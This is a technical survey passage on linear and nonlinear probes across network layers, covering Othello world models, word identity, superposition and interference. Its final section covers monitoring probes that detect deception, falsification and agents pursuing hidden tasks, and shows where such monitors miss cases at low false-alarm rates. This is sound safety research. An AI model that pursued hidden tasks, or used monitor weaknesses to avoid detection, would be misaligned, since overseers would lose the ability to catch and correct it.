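| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 28.3 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 28.9 | 26.4 |

The curves for the two probes differ in shape as well as level. Between layers 3 and 7, the nonlinear probe's error falls by almost two thirds, so the board is becoming easier to recover. The linear probe gets slightly worse over the same layers, which on its own would look like a late decline. Both probes get worse at layer 8, and there is no later layer in which to check whether the information survived.

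Results from the untrained network suggest that the nonlinear probe could not have computed the board from the moves on its own. The untrained network's activations also carry some information about the moves, but switching to a nonlinear probe lowered the error by at most 2.5 points there, compared with up to 20.5 points in the trained network.

### Mine or yours instead of black or white

Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represents the board, it doesn't do so in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by labelling each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours") instead of black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the mine/yours labels but never exceeded 75.0% on black and white.

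To see why the labels matter so much, let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $p$ be $+1$ when black is the current player and $-1$ when white is. A disc belongs to the current player when $m = cp$ is $+1$. Multiplying both sides by $p$ gives

$$c = mp.$$

If the model stores $m$, the colour is a product of two quantities, as in the two-bit example. The direction that corresponds to black on one move corresponds to white on the next, so no fixed set of weights works for both. A linear probe trained only on moves where black is the current player should decode the colours easily, because $p$ is then constant.

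This also explains why the colour probes did so much better than chance. About 53% of squares are empty, averaged over a game. A probe that knew exactly which squares were empty and tossed a coin for the colour of the rest would be right

$$0.53 + 0.47 \times 0.5 \approx 76.5\%$$

of the time, close to what the linear probes scored in both studies. They had probably learned which squares were filled and very little about colour.

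The new labels also match something the model uses. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the residual stream to change the owner of one disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more complicated edits, based on the nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors. Some attention heads also attend only to every other move, which means they attend to one player's moves.

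The published depth curve for the mine-or-yours probe starts at 90.9% in a column labelled as the embedding. But a probe on the embedding could tell empty squares from filled ones only 76.8% of the time, so the 90.9% probably belongs to the next layer. Shifting the curve by one layer doesn't affect the conclusion.

The board representation doesn't seem to be limited to one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method.

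A poor choice of labels can make probe accuracy dip in some layers, as well as keep it low throughout. If a network stored discs by owner in its middle layers and by colour before and after, a colour probe's accuracy would fall in the middle layers and then recover, while an owner probe's accuracy would rise and then fall.

### Word identity and inflection in language models

We have no rulebook for natural language from which to derive better labels. Li and Subramani compared linear and nonlinear probes on a word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The table shows how accurately linear probes predict the lexeme in English text at different relative depths.

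| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.5% | 79.9% | 61.0% | 65.4% | 59.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | 91.4% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 30.9% |

Linear probe accuracy dipped around half depth in Qwen and Gemma, hardly dipped in Llama, and only declined in DeBERTa, a masked model. For inflection, linear probes scored between 91% and 98% at all five depths in all four models.

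The nonlinear probe again had one hidden layer, this time with 64 units. It removed the dip in Qwen2.5-1.5B but not in Gemma-2-2B. On nouns, averaged over all layers, it raised accuracy from 65.2% to 74.7% in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only from 75.7% to 76.3% in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-6.9B it was less accurate than the linear probe, at 77.4% against 85.6%.

A nonlinear probe can do worse than a linear one because it isn't always a more general version of it. Here the nonlinear probe had to compress each vector to 64 numbers before choosing among a large vocabulary of words, and the linear probe had no such bottleneck. Li and Subramani also used different training objectives, fitting the linear probe by least squares with a small weight penalty and the nonlinear probe by cross-entropy. The result for Qwen fits recoding, but part of the improvement could come from the training objective. Training a linear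 probe with cross-entropy on the same layers would show whether it does.

Gemma's dip isn't good evidence of loss either, because the causal-mask argument about the dip that Rizwan and colleagues found applies here too.

### Control tasks and the right strength for a probe

Li and Subramani state that word identity becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth, but the support for this depends on the measure. An earlier version of their paper compared linear and nonlinear probes by accuracy, and the nonlinear probe did better on English word identity in most models. The latest version compares them by selectivity, and the linear probe mostly does better.

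Selectivity comes from work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019. They were concerned that a flexible probe might memorise the labels of individual words, so they proposed a control task. Every word form gets a random label, so that "walked" might always have label 7 and "jumps" label 2. A probe can only do well on this task by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is then

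$$\text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

By this measure, the nonlinear probe's extra accuracy on word identity is suspect, because its gain over the linear probe is even larger on random labels. Li and Subramani conclude that the extra capacity tends to fit spurious correlations.

However, selectivity is an awkward measure for word identity in particular. To name the lexeme of "walked", a probe has to recognise "walked", and it needs to do the same to name the random label. The real task differs mainly in that "walk" and "walked" share an answer. The figures for linear probes on Gemma-2-2B illustrate the problem. (The control rows are accuracy minus selectivity.)

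| Relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity, accuracy | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Word identity, control | 90.8% | 68.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Word identity, selectivity | 3.6 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| Inflection, accuracy | 93.6% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Inflection, control | 80.5% | 50.8% | 39.8% | 50.8% | 43.6% |
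| Inflection, selectivity | 13.1 | 46.6 | 56.5 | 46.4 | 51.2 |

Accuracy on the random labels shows the same dip as accuracy on the real ones, so subtracting one from the other removes the dip. The shared dip suggests that the linear probe has more trouble telling word forms apart at half depth, whatever their labels, so the dip need not be an artefact. For inflection, selectivity is highest at half depth even though accuracy is slightly lower there than at 25% or 75%, because control accuracy drops further. A selectivity curve is therefore hard to interpret without the two accuracy curves.

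Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the strongest probe available, because it gives the tightest lower bound on the information in a layer. This makes sense for testing whether a layer has lost a property, but a strong probe can easily mislead about how accessible the property is or whether the model has already computed it.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) compared two ways of decoding the layers of Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix directly to each layer, while the other method applies a trained nonlinear correction first. For prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the nonlinear method found the next item 91% of the time at layer 5. The logit lens found it 60% of the time at layer 20 and never found it before layer 18. Billa takes the gap as evidence that the middle layers encode the answer nonlinearly.

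This argument has two problems. The logit lens isn't a trained linear probe, so its failure doesn't show that such a probe would fail. A version with a learned linear correction found the answers 2 to 5 layers earlier, which narrows but doesn't close the gap. More importantly, the nonlinear probe may be doing the task itself. Once attention has copied "Wednesday" to the last token, the probe could learn from its training examples that Thursday comes next, whether or not the model has worked this out. One could check by retraining the probe with an arbitrary "next" day for each day. If it learned those answers just as well, its high score at layer 5 would be weak evidence that the model had computed the answer.

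### How data, width and scale bend the curve

A depth curve can also bend because the same training recipe suits some layers better than others. Suppose we fit an ordinary linear regression with $d$ features to $n$ examples. With Gaussian features and noise, the expected squared error on new data is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n-1}{n-d-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error of the best possible linear probe. The fraction is the cost of having limited data, and it grows quickly as $d$ approaches $n$. Take two layers from which the best linear probe would explain exactly 90% of the variance, one with 256 features and the other with 2,048.

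| | 3,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with 256 features | 89% | 90% |
| Layer with 2,048 features | 68% | 89% |

With 3,000 examples, the wide layer looks much worse, although the property is equally decodable from both layers. This effect matters most for convolutional networks, whose width changes with depth, and for comparisons between a transformer's residual stream and its wider feedforward activations.

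The residual stream has the same width at every layer, but a weight penalty can still treat the layers differently. With a penalty $\lambda$, ridge regression effectively uses

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2 + \lambda}$$

directions, where $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the matrix of training activations. Directions with $\sigma_j^2$ far below $\lambda$ hardly count. Multiplying all the activations by 10 has the same effect on the predictions as dividing $\lambda$ by 100. So if the vectors grow tenfold between two layers, a fixed penalty is a hundred times weaker at the later one. Depending on how much data there is, this can favour either layer. Choosing the penalty separately for each layer, on held-out data, avoids most of the problem.

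Standardising the features, so that each coordinate has the same variance, also removes differences in overall scale. But converting the probe's weights back to the original coordinates then divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which amplifies coordinates that barely vary. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that this matters if one later intervenes on the probe's direction. In a pretrained Mamba model, the resulting direction held no more of the activations' variance than a random one. Deleting it had almost no effect on the model, but Jiang doesn't take this as evidence that the model ignores the probed property.

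Some kinks at the ends of a depth curve come from how the software records hidden states. For Pythia models, the standard list of hidden states contains the residual stream before each block, but its last entry is taken after the final normalisation. Mamba's blocks return their output and the running sum separately, so storing only the sum gives a vector that lacks the latest block's output. According to Jiang, the relative difference between this vector and the true residual stream is 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end.

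### Testing a probe on other layers

Another way to detect recoding is to train a linear probe on one layer and test it on the others. Doing this for every pair gives a matrix, where the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ shows how well the probe from layer $i$ works on layer $j$. The diagonal is the ordinary depth curve. The other cells can show several things:

- If a probe transfers well, the two layers represent the property along roughly the same direction.
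- If each layer's own probe works but neither transfers, the direction has changed, even if the depth curve is flat.
- If a probe scores well below chance on another layer, the two classes have swapped sides along its direction.
- If a borrowed probe beats the layer's own probe by more than chance would explain, the layer's own probe didn't train properly. With enough data, the best linear probe for a layer can't be worse than one from somewhere else.

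The most useful cell for studying a dip is one where the probe was trained on a layer before the dip and tested on a layer after it. If the probe transfers well, the property has returned to its old direction. In the two-bit example, the probe from layer 1 works perfectly on layer 3, but on layer 2 it reads the product $ab$ and gets half the answers right.

Accuracy can be misleading in these tests because activations shift and grow from layer to layer, so a threshold fitted on one layer may be wrong for another. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

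In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Greek word order. Greek marks grammatical roles with case endings, so in "the teacher that the student likes is leaving", the verb "likes" can also come before "the student" without changing the meaning. They ran 128 such sentences through a Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to distinguish the subject-first order, which they call canonical, from the verb-first order. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance at the end. Probes trained on one of layers 5 to 19 also worked well on the others in that range.

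They then trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 together and tested it on each earlier layer. Its AUROC was significantly below 0.5 over a run of early layers, and the signs of the probe weights reversed around layer 22. They conclude that the late layers recode word order towards the canonical form rather than simply losing it.

On those early layers, the late probe labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as canonical. This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems, because the probe also labelled 98.0% of the canonical sentences as canonical. A shift in the activations could cause both results without any reversal. The AUROC below 0.5 is better evidence, since a shift alone wouldn't change the order of the scores.

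Even so, it is hard to say what reversed, because each probe received only four numbers per sentence and layer: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the activations. The relationship between word order and these statistics reversed, but the model's own representation of word order may not have changed direction. The late probe was also trained on layers where word order is barely decodable, so its weights could be partly noise. Zacharopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,024 sentences and in two related models, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. They acknowledge that only an intervention could conclusively establish recoding. A simpler first step would be to recompute the matrix with probes trained on the activation vectors themselves.

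When a probe trained on one layer fails on another, the property may still be linearly decodable there. Jiang shows this within a single layer by deleting the direction a probe uses and training a new probe on what remains. In a small Mamba model that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, the new probe scored 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before the deletion. For example, if a layer holds the vector $(y, y)$ and the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate breaks the probe, but a new one can read the second. A later layer that overwrote only the first coordinate would break a probe trained on the earlier layer in the same way, so a failed transfer should always be followed by training a new probe on the later layer.

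To make a property undetectable by linear probes, Jiang had to delete one direction after another until no new probe beat chance. Deleting all of these directions reduced the task accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

### Adding earlier layers back

Some studies give the probe more than one layer at a time. *Derivational Probing* (2025) did this for grammar in BERT. Its probe learns a linear map under which the distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Earlier studies had found that such probes do best in BERT's middle layers and worse near the output, but in *Derivational Probing* the score levelled off around the middle instead of falling.

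The difference comes from the input. At layer $\ell$, the probe received a weighted average of all layers up to that point,

$$m^{\ell} = \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} w_k h^k,$$

with learned weights $w_k$. If the late layers represent grammar badly, training can give them weights close to zero, so apart from imperfect training the score has no reason to fall. The flat curve therefore doesn't show that BERT's late layers keep the grammar in linear form. A cumulative curve is useful for finding where a property becomes decodable, but it hides any later decline.

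Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, used a more local version. They gave a small nonlinear probe layer $i$ together with layer $i-1$ and measured the gain over layer $i-1$ alone:

$$\text{gain}_i = \text{Acc}([h_i; h_{i-1}]) - \text{Acc}(h_{i-1}).$$

In BERT models for seven languages, the first three layers accounted for about 76% of the total gain for parts of speech. Ordinary accuracy peaked later, on average at layer 3.6 for words used as their most common part of speech and at layer 6.1 for the others. The layer with the highest accuracy is therefore often not the one that contributed most.

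This measure would be useful for studying dips if it paired the layer after the dip with the last layer before it where probe accuracy was high, instead of with the previous layer. If the pair did no better than the earlier layer alone, the recovery would only have restored what was readable before the dip. If the pair did clearly better, the later layer would have made something new readable.

### Telling the causes apart

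The table lists four causes of a dip, which respond differently to four changes in the probe, but no single test identifies the cause. "All token positions" means giving the probe each token's vector separately instead of an average or the last token's vector. "Real loss" means that the activations at the dip no longer contain the information, so it has to reach later layers by another route, such as a skip connection.

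| Cause of the dip | Nonlinear probe | More examples | All token positions | Probe from another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding | Dip shrinks if the probe can undo the recoding | Dip stays | Dip usually stays | Fails inside the dip, may work again after it |
| Too little data | Dip stays or deepens | Dip shrinks | Dip stays or deepens | May beat the layer's own probe |
| Pooling | Dip usually stays | Dip stays | Dip shrinks | Usually fails on the pooled vector |
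| Real loss | Dip stays | Dip stays | Dip stays | Fails |

Word-identity accuracy dips in Gemma-2-2B, but because of the causal mask, any information that later layers recover from the word itself can't have been lost at the dip. Pooling isn't the cause either, because the probes read single tokens. The dip also appeared with a nonlinear probe, but that probe had only 64 hidden units. The remaining possible causes are a recoding too complicated for this probe, too little training data, or interference from other features. The next step would be to try a wider probe trained on more examples.

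## Interference between superposed features

Interference from other features is one possible cause of the word-identity dip in Gemma-2-2B that has not been ruled out. A feature is a property that the network represents along some direction, such as whether a text is in French. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, their directions overlap, so a probe for one feature also picks up part of the others. Probe accuracy could therefore fall at a layer simply because more features are active there.

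### Why sparse features share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues described superposition in 2022 using very small networks that had to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. When most features were zero most of the time, the networks gave many of them overlapping directions instead of dropping the less important ones.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show the advantage with a case small enough to solve by hand. Two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The layer has a single dimension, which holds

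$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

A decoder can output $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for $f_2$. Both outputs are exact unless both features are active. In that case the features cancel and the decoder outputs 0 for both, so the total squared error averages $2p^2$. Storing only $f_1$ and always guessing 0 for $f_2$ gives an average squared error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

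### Linear and nonlinear superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call a set of features superposed if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder recovers every feature with an $R^2$ of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, for a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reach that score, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear one can.

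In the one-dimensional example, the ReLU decoder has an $R^2$ of $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.95 at $p = 0.05$. The best linear decoder has an $R^2$ of 0.5 no matter how rare the features are, because half the variance of $h$ comes from the other feature. With a tolerance of 0.1, both features are in nonlinear superposition.

A linear classifier can still predict that $f_1$ is active whenever $h$ is above 0.5, and it is wrong only when both features are active, which happens 0.25% of the time. The definitions concern how well a decoder recovers a feature's value, whereas a classifier only has to separate two groups with a threshold. Nonlinear superposition therefore doesn't always make a linear probe inaccurate.

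### How much interference to expect

Suppose a layer's vector is $h = \sum_j z_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, with length 1, and $z_j$ is the feature's strength. The simplest way to read feature $i$ is to take the dot product with its own direction:

$$a_i^\top h = z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\, a_i^\top a_j.$$

The sum on the right is the interference. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of two random directions has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, the variances add up to $k/d$, so the interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$.

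The readout is then centred on 1 when the feature is present and on 0 when it is absent. With a threshold of 0.5, the error rate in both cases is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{k/d}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For $d = 1{,}000$:

| Other active features | Standard deviation of the interference | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | Almost 0 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 1.3% |
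| 100 | 0.32 | 5.7% |
| 200 | 0.45 | 13% |
| 400 | 0.63 | 21% |

If 50 other features were active at an early layer, 200 at a middle one and 50 at a late one, probe accuracy would fall from 98.7% to 87% and then rise back to 98.7%. The middle layer would have lost no information, because different sets of active features almost always add up to different vectors.

Whatever a block writes to the residual stream stays there by default, so interference should build up with depth. On its own, this would make probe accuracy decline in the late layers. For accuracy to recover after a fall, later blocks have to cancel some of the other features or strengthen the probed one.

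The calculation assumes that the directions are random, that every active feature has the same strength, and that the other active features are unrelated to the probed one. Unequal strengths can change the result a lot. In general the variance is $\sum_j z_j^2 / d$, so one feature at strength 10 interferes as much as 100 features at strength 1. The normal distribution is a reasonable approximation. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, simulated this readout with up to 24 active features and found that the approximation closely matched the failure rate when failures were rare.

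### When a trained probe does better

A trained probe doesn't have to use the feature's own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives an example with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" lies along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Projecting onto the "cat" direction gives $z_{\text{cat}} + 0.6\, z_{\text{happy}}$. A probe with weights $(1, -0.75)$ is perpendicular to "happy" and gives exactly $z_{\text{cat}}$.

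A probe can avoid every other feature in this way if the layer has at least as many dimensions as features and no feature's direction is a combination of the others. With $m$ features and $d < m$ dimensions, it can't. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the survey by Shi and colleagues gives a lower limit on the error of any linear readout, so the average $R^2$ is at most $d/m$. For random directions, this amounts to multiplying the variance of the interference by about $1 - d/m$.

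With 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the best linear probe therefore halves the variance, and the error rate at $k = 200$ drops from 13% to 5% or 6%. With 20,000 features, it removes only 5% of the variance, and the error rate hardly changes. Training also helps when a few strong features cause most of the interference, because the probe can avoid those features.

A probe may also do well because only a few features vary in its training data, but this advantage can disappear on new data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial features. In a small version of the experiment, feature 1 appears only with feature 2 during training, but with feature 3 in the test. A probe for feature 1 can score well in training by relying partly on feature 2.

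Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse coding, which searches, separately for each input, for a small set of feature directions that add up to the activation vector. With up to 500 features, sparse coding reached 92% accuracy on new combinations and linear probes reached 83%. Sparse coding had to learn the feature directions from data, and when the researchers supplied the true directions, its accuracy was about 97%.

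### How many dimensions linear probes need

Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read all $m$ features to within a fixed error, whichever $k$ of them are active. They proved that the width has to grow at least in proportion to

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k},$$

and that a width proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough. Nonlinear decoders that exploit sparsity need a width proportional to only $k \log(m/k)$. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the two requirements at about 20,000 and 920 dimensions. These figures leave out constant factors, so they illustrate the gap but don't say how wide a real model should be.

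The square comes from the worst case. Each overlap between random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and if all $k$ overlaps push the same way, they add up to $k/\sqrt{d}$ instead of $\sqrt{k/d}$. Vompa drops the worst case and asks only that the readout works with high probability for a given set of active features. Without other noise, the simple readout then keeps the error on every feature below $\varepsilon$, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, if

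$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

With a million features, 100 of them active, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives about 15,300 dimensions. Most of those dimensions are needed to get all million readouts right at once. By the earlier formula, a single probe with a 1% error rate needs only about 2,200, so the theorems are stricter than necessary for monitoring one property.

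*The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that the $k \log m$ scale is specific to random directions read with a threshold, and that other codes can work with fewer dimensions. Therefore, comparing the number of features with a layer's width doesn't establish how the layer stores them.

### Features that occur together

Interference can help a probe when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text, then trained small networks to compress and reconstruct these records. Related words ended up with overlapping directions, so "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". This arrangement was more common when the compressed layer was very small or when training penalised large weights.

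Suppose the directions for "Christmas" and "December" have a dot product of 0.3. In a passage with both words, the readout for "Christmas" is 1.3 instead of 1, which leaves more room for other interference. In a passage with only "December", the readout is 0.3 instead of 0, which is closer to the threshold but still below it. The overlap helps on balance if the words usually appear together. Vompa points out that it doesn't help with an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". Estimates based on random directions may therefore be too pessimistic for ordinary text and too optimistic for unusual text.

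### Three predictions about dips

If crowding causes a dip, accuracy should fall further for weak features. For a feature at half strength, with the threshold at 0.25, accuracy would fall from 87% with 50 other active features to 71% with 200. That is a fall of 16 points, compared with 12 for a feature at full strength. Accuracy should also be lower for rare features, but for a different reason, since the formula doesn't depend on how often the probed feature occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues informally that frequent and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare ones together does less harm. One could test this by comparing the word-identity dip for common and rare words, using the same number of training examples for each word so that a lack of data doesn't lower accuracy for the rare ones.

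The dip should also grow with the number of active features. The double peak in Llama-3.3-70B counts slightly against this prediction because it appeared in texts as short as "A church and organ", which probably activate relatively few features. A better test would compare the dip for the same word in plain and complicated sentences of equal length.

Finally, the dip should shrink in wider models. With 200 other active features, going from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions reduces the error rate from 13% to 1.3%. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) suggests that larger models compress their features less, which could explain why their representations resemble one another more. But the error rate depends on the ratio $k/d$, and a larger model may also have more features active at once.

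Bogdan's results go against the simple version of this prediction, since the dip appeared in the Llama model with 8,192 dimensions and not in the one with 3,072. In wav2vec 2.0, the dip appeared when a model of the same size was trained on more data. That would fit the prediction if the extra data taught the model more features, but nobody has counted them.

### Feature counts from sparse autoencoders

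Researchers estimate a layer's features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a long list of directions and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The user must choose how many directions the autoencoder may use per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, looked for the right number by measuring how much the learned directions overlap. In simulations, the overlap was lowest when the chosen number matched the true number of active features.

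In Gemma-2-2B (layers 5 and 12) and Llama-3.2-1B (layer 7), the overlap rose sharply below about 200 features per token, and probes that used a few autoencoder features also worked best near 200. Under the simple assumptions, 200 active features in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would give an error rate of 4.5%, so interference could plausibly be large enough to affect how probe accuracy changes across layers.

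The two Gemma layers, 5 and 12, are at about 20% and 50% of depth, near the start and end of the fall in word-identity accuracy. If crowding caused that fall, more features should be active at layer 12 than at layer 5, but the estimate is about 200 at both. These estimates are too rough to count strongly against crowding. With a different type of autoencoder, the estimate for layer 12 is closer to 250 to 300. An increase from 200 to 350 would be enough to raise the error rate from 4.5% to 10%.

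*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) measures the effective number of features in each layer of Pythia-70M. This number is the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares of total activation across many texts, much as matrix-based entropy gives an effective number of directions. It rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again and fell at the end. On its own, the fall in the middle layers would suggest less interference there.

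The effective number of features is measured over the whole dataset, but interference depends on how many features are active at the same time. Two layers could each use 1,000 features equally often, so that both have an effective number of 1,000, but with 10 active per token in one layer and 200 in the other. In Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, the error rate would be about 0.02% with 10 active features and 21% with 200.

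Bereska and colleagues don't compare their counts with probe accuracy at each layer, and no other study seems to. Superposition is therefore a possible but untested explanation for dips in accuracy. A direct test would estimate the number and strength of the features active on each token at every layer, use these estimates to predict probe accuracy across layers, and compare the predictions with the measured accuracy of trained probes.

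The closest evidence is indirect. If interference substantially reduced the accuracy of linear probes, sparse coding should outperform them on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the two on eight text classification tasks at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy and linear probes averaged 95.6%. The gap in Pythia-70M was equally small.

Interference therefore probably lowers probe accuracy only slightly on tasks like these, which include recognising the topic or language of a text. However, these properties are probably strong features, and the sparse coding method may not have learned the right directions. Repeating the comparison with word-identity labels would be more informative, because layer 12 is near the bottom of Gemma-2-2B's dip.

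### Crowding and recoding

Recoding can cause a dip in probe accuracy without any crowding, as in the two-bit example, where layer 2 holds only two quantities in its two dimensions. Using a nonlinear probe may not distinguish recoding from interference, because the probe could succeed by undoing the recoding or by filtering out the interference.

Testing a probe from an earlier layer is more useful, because it should fail if the later layer has recoded the property. If the later layer has only added more features, the property still lies along its old direction. A probe trained before the dip should then keep much of its accuracy at the later layer, and may come close to the accuracy of a probe trained on that layer.

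Scores along the old direction can also help distinguish added interference from the replacement of $a$ with $ab$. Added interference widens the spread of scores within each class but leaves the distance between the two class averages about the same, while the replacement reduces that distance to zero.

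## Choosing a layer for a monitoring probe

A monitoring probe reads the activations of a deployed model to flag a behaviour or state, such as a made-up answer or an attempt to deceive. Unlike a research probe, it has to work on inputs that nobody has labelled and raise few enough false alarms for people to check them. The layer where probe accuracy is highest isn't always the best one for this.

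### Few false alarms on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so 92% of its alarms are false. It therefore makes sense to fix a low false-alarm rate first, then measure the share of harmful conversations the probe catches at that rate (its recall).

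AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold in use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe on layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification in the records of Gemini agents. But it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with the same AUROC would catch about 79% and 71%, respectively.

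Monitors with fairly similar AUROCs can also differ widely in recall. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, then used them to catch agents pursuing a hidden task. They compared the probes with Kimi K3, a language model that monitored the agents' visible actions. The AUROCs were fairly similar, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than Kimi K3 did.

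Recall at the intended false-alarm rate is therefore better than AUROC for comparing layers, but it takes more data to measure. With 1,000 harmless examples, only ten lie above the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, so the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

In deployment, a probe's inputs will also differ from its training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They chose each threshold on validation data, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. Every test set contained a different kind of data from the training and validation sets. Probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. New ways of combining information across tokens addressed this without training on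 long prompts, but generalising to other kinds of new input also required more varied training data.

Unfamiliar inputs can also change which layer is best. In the image models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, the most accurate probes came from earlier layers as the images became more corrupted. If language models behave similarly, a layer chosen on familiar data may be too late in the network for unfamiliar inputs.

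### Hallucination, code correctness and unanswerable questions

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) probed every layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to detect whether an answer or claim was true. On three natural-language datasets, the linear probes all peaked between 41% and 71% of depth, with AUROC at the best layer ranging from 0.904 to 0.998. A nonlinear probe peaked later, at about 90% of depth.

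These scores may not carry over to a deployed monitor, because the answers came from the datasets, not the models. On HaluEval, where each question came with a relevant passage, a simple measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention reached an AUROC of up to 0.941. Surface differences between the true and false answers probably explain part of the near-perfect probe scores there. Each test set had only about 80 examples, so an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, and the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

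In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used probes to predict, before Qwen3-4B wrote any code, whether it would solve a programming task. The probes used the hidden state at the last prompt token on 444 tasks. AUROC was highest at layer 30 of 36, but Di Cicco tested only layers 29 to 36, so the true peak may well be earlier. AUROC also barely varied, falling from 0.878 at layer 30 to 0.873 at the last layer.

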